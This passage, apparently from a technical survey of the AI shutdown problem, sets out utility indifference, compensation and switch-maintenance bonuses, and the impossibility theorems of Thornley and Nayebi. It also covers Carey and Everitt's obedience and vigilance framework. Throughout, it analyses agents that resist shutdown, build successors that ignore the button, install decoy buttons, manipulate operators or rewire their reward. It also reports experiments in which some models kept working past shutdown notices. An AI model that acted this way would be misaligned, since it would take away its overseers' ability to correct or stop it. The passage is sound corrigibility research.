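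The vetoes remove the direct motive to influence the button, since each subagent treats its position as fixed, but the other faults of causal indifference remain. The first subagent would still rather lock people out of the site than risk an attack when the button fails. The second does not object, because it calculates as if the button works, so the agent locks them out. Neither subagent uses the real probability of a press, so the pair also fails the accurate-belief condition.

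The second subagent protects the switch, even against small losses, as long as the fallback includes a working switch. But it represents only the shutdown objective. To keep the agent open to other changes, designers would need a subagent for each objective that people might later choose, and every additional veto makes it harder for the agent to act at all.

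## What has been proved about meeting the conditions together

When Taylor and colleagues posed the problem in 2016, they knew of no construction that met all three conditions, which left open whether one could exist. Proving that none can exist requires stating the conditions exactly, and the answer depends on how strict they are.

### What each condition asks of a utility function

Whatever utility function U an agent maximises, the value of a first action a splits into the cases with and without a press:

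E[U; a] = q(a) · V_S(a) + (1 − q(a)) · V_N(a)

As before, q(a) is the probability of a press. V_S(a) is the expected value of the combined function U if somebody presses, and V_N(a) is its expected value if nobody does. The lower-case v_S and v_N still refer to the designers' original functions, U_S and U_N.

If the agent raises the press probability by Δ without changing anything else, its expected utility changes by Δ · (V_S(a) − V_N(a)). V_S(a) and V_N(a) must therefore be equal for the agent to have no reason to raise or lower that probability. A compensation term achieves this by making both equal to v_N(a).

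The no-incentive condition does not determine what the common value should be. Designers can add any amount g(a) to both cases, and the two stay equal:

U = U_N + g(a) if nobody presses

U = U_S + f(a) + g(a) if somebody presses

The agent now values each first action at v_N(a) + g(a). To give it a reason to stay updatable, designers must make g(a) higher for actions that keep the switch working. The compensated agent that gave up its switch for any gain had no such term. An agent can therefore be exactly indifferent to whether anybody presses the switch and still prefer to keep it working.

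The accurate-belief condition is harder to meet this way. It requires the agent to weigh outcomes by their real probabilities and to value them with U_N or U_S, depending on whether there is a press. Adding g(a) doesn't help, because v_N(a) still leaves out every case with a press.

### A bonus for a working switch

The simplest choice is g(a) = κ · w(a), where κ is a fixed bonus and w(a) is the probability that everything the agent controls would stop if somebody pressed the button. On the building site, w is 0 for the successor that ignores the button and 1 for the other three plans:

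| Plan | No bonus | Bonus of 0.05 | Bonus of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work plainly | 10 | 10.05 | 12 |
| Discourage pressing | 9 | 9.05 | 11 |
| Provoke pressing | 9 | 9.05 | 11 |
| Build a successor that ignores the button | 10.1 | 10.1 | 10.1 |

Any bonus above 0.1 makes the agent choose plain work. Holtman's penalty for losing the ability to shut down well has a similar effect, but its threshold, unlike the bonus's, depends on the scale of U_S.

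In return, the agent will give up as much as the full bonus to maintain the switch, so with a bonus of 2 it would give up as much as 2 units of U_N to repair a dead one. An agent with a strict priority would inspect a good switch forever, but this agent soon stops. If the switch fails 1 time in 100 and each inspection halves that chance, the first inspection is worth 0.01 units, the next 0.005, and so on. However, the most the agent will give up does not depend on how likely a press is. At a press probability of 0.05, it would still give up 2 units, while the benchmark that weights each side by its probability would allow only 0.26.

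A fixed bonus can also become too small. If a new contract multiplies every figure for U_N by 100, leaving out the stop command gains 10 units, which outweighs a bonus of 2. The bonus is also the same for a tidy shutdown and a clumsy one, as long as everything stops. Designers could instead use g(a) = λ · v_S(a), which meets the minimal updatability condition in full. The scale of U_S would then matter again.

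They also have to define "working". Nayebi calls the switch functional in a given state if the agent, after waiting for approval and receiving the reply "off", ends up in one of the shutdown states. As written, the set of shutdown states includes every state that follows such a reply, so every switch counts as functional. The definition needs an independent description of shutdown, which is difficult to write for the same reason as U_S.

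A button that works perfectly can also be useless if the agent keeps people from pressing it. Thornley lists ways an agent could do this, including misleading arguments, promises, threats and a decoy button. An agent that installed a decoy would keep its bonus, because the real button would still work. Trainers could punish each trick they think of, but they could not tell whether the agent had learned a general aversion to manipulating the button or had only learned to avoid those tricks. They also would not know whether the aversion was strong enough to withstand a temptation larger than any in training.

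The bonus leaves managing the news untouched. Reassuring the operators when the ground is firm and alarming them when it is soft still beats plain work by about 0.7, because the button works under both plans. Designers could remove this particular motive by calculating the compensation separately for each piece of news x that the agent will receive:

f(a, x) = E[U_N | no press, x; a] − E[U_S | press, x; a]

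The agent then weighs firm and soft ground at their real probabilities and values the manipulative plan at 9, less than the 10 from plain work. This satisfies the strong form of the no-incentive condition for every fact on the designers' list, but the agent can still exploit facts that are not on it. The formula also fails if a piece of news makes a press certain, because the expected value of U_N given no press is then undefined. Tails is such a piece of news once the agent has built its mechanical arm.

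### A version that no agent can meet

The benchmark for upkeep is a stronger demand, because it combines updatability with accurate beliefs. Even the basic form of the no-incentive condition contradicts it. Suppose the agent can give its switch light or full upkeep, and can leave its operators calm or make them worried:

| Plan | U_N if nobody presses | U_S if somebody presses | Probability of a press | Value at the real probabilities |
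|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light upkeep, calm operators | 10 | 3 | 0.3 | 7.9 |
| Full upkeep, calm operators | 9 | 5 | 0.3 | 7.8 |
| Light upkeep, worried operators | 10 | 3 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| Full upkeep, worried operators | 9 | 5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |

The benchmark favours light upkeep when the operators are calm and full upkeep when they are worried. But the no-incentive condition requires the agent to value each level of upkeep the same whether the operators are calm or worried, since v_N and v_S are the same. If it prefers light upkeep with calm operators, it must also prefer it with worried ones, so no agent with transitive preferences over the four plans can satisfy both the benchmark and the condition. The value of a switch depends on how likely people are to use it, and an agent that is indifferent to that likelihood cannot take it into account when ranking its plans.

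Designers can avoid the contradiction by requiring less of the agent. The agent could weigh every plan by the press probability of a default plan. With a default probability of 0.3, it would work plainly on the building site, but it would misjudge upkeep for any plan that changed the probability. Alternatively, an agent with incomplete preferences could rank one plan against another only when both have the same press probability. It would then have no preference between plain work and discouraging a press.

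This argument does not settle the original problem, because Taylor and colleagues asked only for reasonable beliefs and some incentive to stay updatable, not for the benchmark.

Nayebi offers a more sweeping impossibility result, Proposition 1, about the five requirements of Soares and colleagues. It covers environments with three features:

- Switching off leads to a state that pays 0 forever.
- The agent can rewire its reward, which permanently replaces it with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward.
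- Some catastrophic states still pay the agent a positive reward.

According to the proposition, no single reward function can make an agent that maximises the discounted sum of that reward meet all five requirements in every such environment. The agent resists shutdown whenever continuing is worth more than 0, and it gets more reward from rewiring than from doing the work honestly.

The proposition shows that a naive reward fails, but this result depends heavily on its premises. Fixing the payoff for shutdown at 0 rules out compensation terms. The proposition also assumes that the agent counts the rewards it would collect after rewiring, whereas an agent that judged the future by its present reward function would see no gain in them. Nayebi's own design also adds five scores into a single number, so using a single number cannot be what makes the naive reward fail. The proposition doesn't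 cover accurate beliefs, which are not among the five requirements.

### Thornley's three theorems

The theorems in Thornley's *The shutdown problem* apply more widely than those of Soares and colleagues, because they do not require the agent to maximise expected utility. The First Theorem concerns an agent whose choice changes the probability of a press and nothing else. The theorem has six premises, stated in terms of lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes with probabilities attached:

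- Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on what else it could choose.
- Backward Induction: the agent predicts its later choices and uses the predictions to choose now.
- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent does not mind, for its own sake, whether it has tried to manipulate the button.
- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: if the agent is indifferent between two parts of a lottery, it does not care how probability is divided between them.
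- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Better Chances: it prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y as the alternative, to a lower one.

An agent that satisfies all six premises will reliably act on any preference it has about whether the button is pressed, by preventing or causing the press. This extends the point about the gap between V_S and V_N to agents that have no utility function.

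An agent might avoid this problem by having no preference about whether the button is pressed. The Second Theorem limits this solution for agents that satisfy Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness (being able to compare every pair of lotteries). If such an agent lacks a preference between X and Y, it prefers anything better than X to Y, and prefers Y to anything worse than X.

In Thornley's example, an agent can discover between zero and five facts in either a short life or a long one, and it prefers more facts to fewer in lives of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. The agent can lack a preference in at most six of them, so it has a preference about shutdown in at least 30. The theorem therefore rules out a complete and transitive agent that discriminates finely between outcomes but is generally neutral about shutdown.

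Manipulating a button usually takes time and resources, which might deter the agent. The Third Theorem shows that a patient agent will often accept this loss. The theorem keeps the premises of the Second Theorem and adds Pareto Indifference, which makes the agent indifferent between two lives with the same achievements at every step and the same shutdown time. The theorem applies wherever the agent is patient, meaning it would accept less now for enough extra later.

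Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and doesn't care whether an idle day comes before shutdown. Then it prefers discovering nothing today and 101 facts tomorrow to discovering 50 today and shutting down at once. It would give up 50 facts to stay on for another day. A more patient agent would give up more, and an impatient agent is of little use for long tasks. Designers therefore cannot rely on the effort involved to deter an agent from manipulating the shutdown button.

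The theorems do not rule out a safe and useful agent, but any such agent must violate at least one premise of the theorem that would otherwise apply to it. Compensation violates Option Set Independence, because the value the agent puts on shutdown depends on what it could otherwise have achieved. POST-agents violate Completeness. Thornley examined the premises and found none that a useful agent could clearly be trained to violate in a way that would clearly keep it safe, but concluded only that each deserved closer study. The theorems also leave out two of the three conditions. They do not require the agent to keep its button working, and they use the agent's own probabilities, whether or not those are accurate.

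### What the theorems imply about real agents

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (June 2026), Thorstad disputes the step from the theorems to the claim that people would struggle to shut down an agent on the verge of causing an existential catastrophe, though not the proofs themselves. In the setting of the First Theorem, nobody has asked the agent to shut down. Thorstad compares the agent to a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog prefers eating the thing to leaving it, but its preference reverses once it hears the order.

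Thorstad therefore adds an earlier step in which people may ask for shutdown, and the request can change the agent's preference in the same way. But the First Theorem still applies after the request. If the agent then prefers shutdown and satisfies the six premises, it will reliably press its own button. This violates the no-incentive condition as Taylor and colleagues stated it, although it is harmless if the request was sensible, and Thorstad does not require agents to avoid causing a press. The added step also starts when people decide whether to ask, so it leaves out anything the agent did earlier to influence that decision. On the building site, an agent that hides its faults may never receive a request. Thorstad also sets aside the repair and preservation of the switch, so the challenge does not cover the updatability condition.

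How agents respond to a request depends partly on whether they regard their goals as settled. Clark conjectures that goals are usually settled, but does not claim to have proved this. Clark also acknowledges Paul Christiano's rival view that training which rewards deference could make corrigibility stable.

Thorstad makes a stronger case against another theorem, which Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar published in 2023. Their agent has learned a reward function that performed perfectly in training, and now faces a new situation where it can shut down or move to states it never saw in training. Some of these states are recurrent, meaning that the agent can always return to them. If a reward function favours shutdown, swapping the rewards of the shutdown state and a recurrent state produces one that favours carrying on, provided the agent is patient enough. Both functions fit the training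 equally well, so if they are equally likely, adding more recurrent states can make shutdown arbitrarily unlikely.

Thorstad objects that they are not equally likely, because trained systems generalise. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one just because it has never seen an albino snake. This objection seems right, and it leaves the theorem with little value as a prediction. Thorstad accepts a more modest worry, that ordinary training may include too few shutdown requests.

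Thorstad thinks experiments do not fill the gap either. In tests by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, three of thirteen models kept working past a shutdown notice 88 to 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to comply reduced this rate to 0 and 2 per cent in two of them, but only to 72 per cent in the third, Grok 4. When another team explained to three leading models how to shut themselves down, the resistance disappeared.

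### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt start from what people need a switch for, and then ask which constructions provide it. In their model, the agent takes a first action, people decide whether to request shutdown, and the agent takes a second action. The model records separately whether the agent and all its subagents really shut down, because the first action may have created something that won't stop. Finally, the outcome has some value U to the people involved. Three definitions do most of the work:

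- The agent is obedient if it and its subagents would certainly shut down if people asked: P(shutdown | do(request)) = 1.
- People are vigilant if they request shutdown whenever, given what they can observe, they should expect carrying on to be worse for them than stopping.
- The agent is cautious if shutting it down would do people no harm on average: E[U if it shuts down] ≥ 0.

Carey and Everitt call an agent shutdown instructable if it is obedient and cautious and makes sure people are vigilant. Without caution, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

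By their Proposition 6, such an agent never leaves people worse off on average than a neutral level of 0. Whenever people should expect carrying on to be worse than stopping, they ask the agent to stop and it does. The outcome is therefore at least as good on average as always shutting down, and caution guarantees that always shutting down is worth at least 0.

Carey and Everitt call an agent non-obstructive if people whose values and behaviour changed would still do at least as well with it as with shutdown. In Theorem 14, they prove that an agent is non-obstructive under every change that preserves vigilance if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. For example, a chatbot might manipulate a user into asking for the opposite of what they want, work this out, and do the opposite of what they ask. That user gets the right result, but somebody who simply wanted the chatbot to obey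 would do worse with it than with shutdown.

These definitions only partly match the three conditions. Obedience covers successors, so it secures updatability for a single shutdown. Vigilance permits more than the no-incentive condition does, because the agent may influence people as long as they still ask for shutdown when they should. The agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. The definitions do not require accurate beliefs, because they describe only behaviour and its results.

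With these definitions, Carey and Everitt could compare earlier constructions side by side:

| Construction | What the proof assumes | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | The plans it might choose all leave people vigilant and shutdown possible; a request is never certain or impossible; every plan is cautious | It obeys every request that actually arrives |
| Causal indifference | The plans it might choose leave people vigilant and are cautious; at least one obedient plan exists | It would obey any request, including one that it never expected |
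| Assistance game | The agent knows people's values and what they observe, and controls its own shutdown; people never request shutdown needlessly | It shuts down whenever it should |

The proofs for both kinds of indifference also require a large enough penalty for failing to shut down. The proof for utility indifference assumes that shutdown stays possible, which excludes the successor that ignores the button. Causal indifference has the formal advantage of needing only one obedient plan, because the agent itself avoids the disobedient ones. But both proofs assume vigilance instead of deriving it.

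Benavoli and colleagues show that the shutdown problem is a special case of the assistance game, in which every act includes a choice about shutdown. The guarantee is weaker in this case, because an agent that shuts down when it should may still fail to follow instructions.

### Harm without an incentive

The appendix to Carey and Everitt's paper describes a case in which both kinds of indifference fail. People want the agent to shut down half the time. If the agent leaves them alone, they request shutdown exactly when they want it. If it manipulates them, they may fail to request it. Manipulation also earns the agent a little extra reward, whether or not the shutdown button is pressed. Agents with either kind of indifference therefore manipulate people and then obey whatever request they receive. People end up with −1/4 on average, whereas shutdown would have given them 0.

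Neither agent manipulates people in order to influence the button. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a precise test for the motive that is missing. Let X be some variable in the agent's surroundings, and let U_{X_d} be the utility if the agent acts as planned except that X takes the value it would have had after a different decision, d. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy,

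E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U]

This means that influencing X, apart from any other effect of the decision, would change the agent's utility. As in Farquhar and colleagues' diagrams, the incentive requires a chain of arrows from the decision through X to the utility. Everitt and colleagues also proved the converse, that any such chain produces the incentive for some choice of numbers.

The test also clarifies the bonus for a working switch. Whether somebody presses the button and whether the button works are different variables, so an agent can have an incentive to control one without the other. Designers want the agent to have an incentive to control whether the button works, but not whether it is pressed. A chain in the diagram shows only that a control incentive is possible. With a compensation term, for example, the agent's utility still depends on the press, so the chain remains, but the term offsets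 what the agent would otherwise gain or lose from the press.

The test covers a single decision and requires designers to know which variables affect which. It can't measure how strong an incentive is. It also ignores side effects, so indifferent agents can pass it and still manipulate people. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) separates intentions, which depend on why an agent chose its policy, from control incentives, which depend on whether control over a variable would help or harm optimal policies.

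The appendix gives a different case in which assistance games fail. People want one of three things, and the agent can earn slightly more by manipulating them, which may garble what they ask for. If the agent knows how manipulation changes their requests, it can still work out what they want. If its prior favours the wrong account of how people respond, it misreads their requests and people get −2/3 on average. Leaving people alone and doing what they ask is worth 2/3 under either account.

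### Requiring the result directly

Carey and Everitt therefore propose constrained optimisation. The agent maximises an ordinary reward, but only over policies that are obedient, cautious and certain to keep people vigilant. If at least one such policy exists, the agent chooses a shutdown instructable one by definition, and it can use its real beliefs about the switch throughout. But the constraints do not remove its incentive to influence whether people press the switch. Vigilant people may request shutdown more often than necessary, so an agent that gets more reward by carrying on gains from talking them out of the unnecessary requests.

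The larger difficulty is that the definitions of vigilance and caution both contain U, the true value of outcomes to people. If designers could write U down, they could build an agent that maximises it and would have much less need for a switch. They want the switch because their statement of U may be wrong, in which case the constraints are wrong too.

Carey and Everitt acknowledge this and suggest approximations that do not require full knowledge of U. To keep people vigilant, designers could have AI advisers debate the merits of a plan, train the agent to explain the consequences of its plans, or use interpretability tools to detect lies. To make the agent cautious, they could penalise large or irreversible effects. Obedience does not depend on people's values, but the agent still has to understand what counts as shutdown. These methods may come close to meeting the conditions, but Theorem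 14 requires vigilance with probability one. If people can miss even one case in which they should have asked for shutdown, then under some values they might hold, the agent leaves them worse off than shutdown would.
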